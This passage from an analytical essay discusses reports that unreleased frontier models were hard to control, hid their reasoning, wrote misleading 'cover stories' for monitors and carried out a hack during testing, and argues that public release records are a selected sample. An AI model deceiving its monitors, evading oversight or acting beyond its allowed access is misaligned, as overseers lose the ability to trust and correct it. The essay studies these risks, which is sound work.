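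On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report relied on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the internal models had been difficult or even impossible to control in tests. These models had not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field, so they weren't superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

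Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In 2025, optimists had relied on the absence of takeover plans from models' written reasoning. If these reports are right, that absence is less reassuring for the newest models, although hidden reasoning doesn't necessarily include such plans.

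OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. In the answers Mills reports, neither company denied that the internal models are hard to control.

The report calls for a little caution because its sources are anonymous, "many" employees could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and a rumour that a model is too powerful to release also makes the company that built it look impressive. But the July hack is public, and Mills says unreleased models were responsible for it. The gap in ability is also partly visible from outside, because the companies have published mathematical proofs that their unreleased models helped produce.

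The public therefore sees only a selected sample of AI models. Suppose a company trains ten models and keeps three in-house because they behave badly in tests. The public uses the seven that behave well and sees a spotless record, which would look the same if the company had withheld one bad model or six. A good public record is evidence that the company's selection and safeguards work. It is much weaker evidence about how models turn out by default, before anyone selects them, which is what the catastrophe argument is about.

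"Safeguarded" needs a qualification, because people also use models whose safeguards have been removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having their safety filters removed. The chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that open models were "getting almost as good" as the best ones. What happens with these models is useful evidence about misuse without safeguards, but it doesn't replace evidence about the strongest internal models, which may behave differently because they are more capable.

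The selection matters for both hypotheses. If a takeoff starts with internal models, the public could notice nothing unusual for months after A has begun to come true. For B, the most relevant models are those closest to being able to act without people, which companies have the most reason to keep in-house. To have warning, outsiders would need to know how large the gap between internal and released models had become, how much research the internal models were doing, and how often they did harmful things that nobody had asked for.

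Keeping a model in-house protects people from misuse by customers, but it protects them less well from the model's own conduct, since the models that hacked Hugging Face did so during testing. Mills reports that employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If the companies do that, the public record could look benign for longer, but outsiders would learn less and less from it about the most capable AI.
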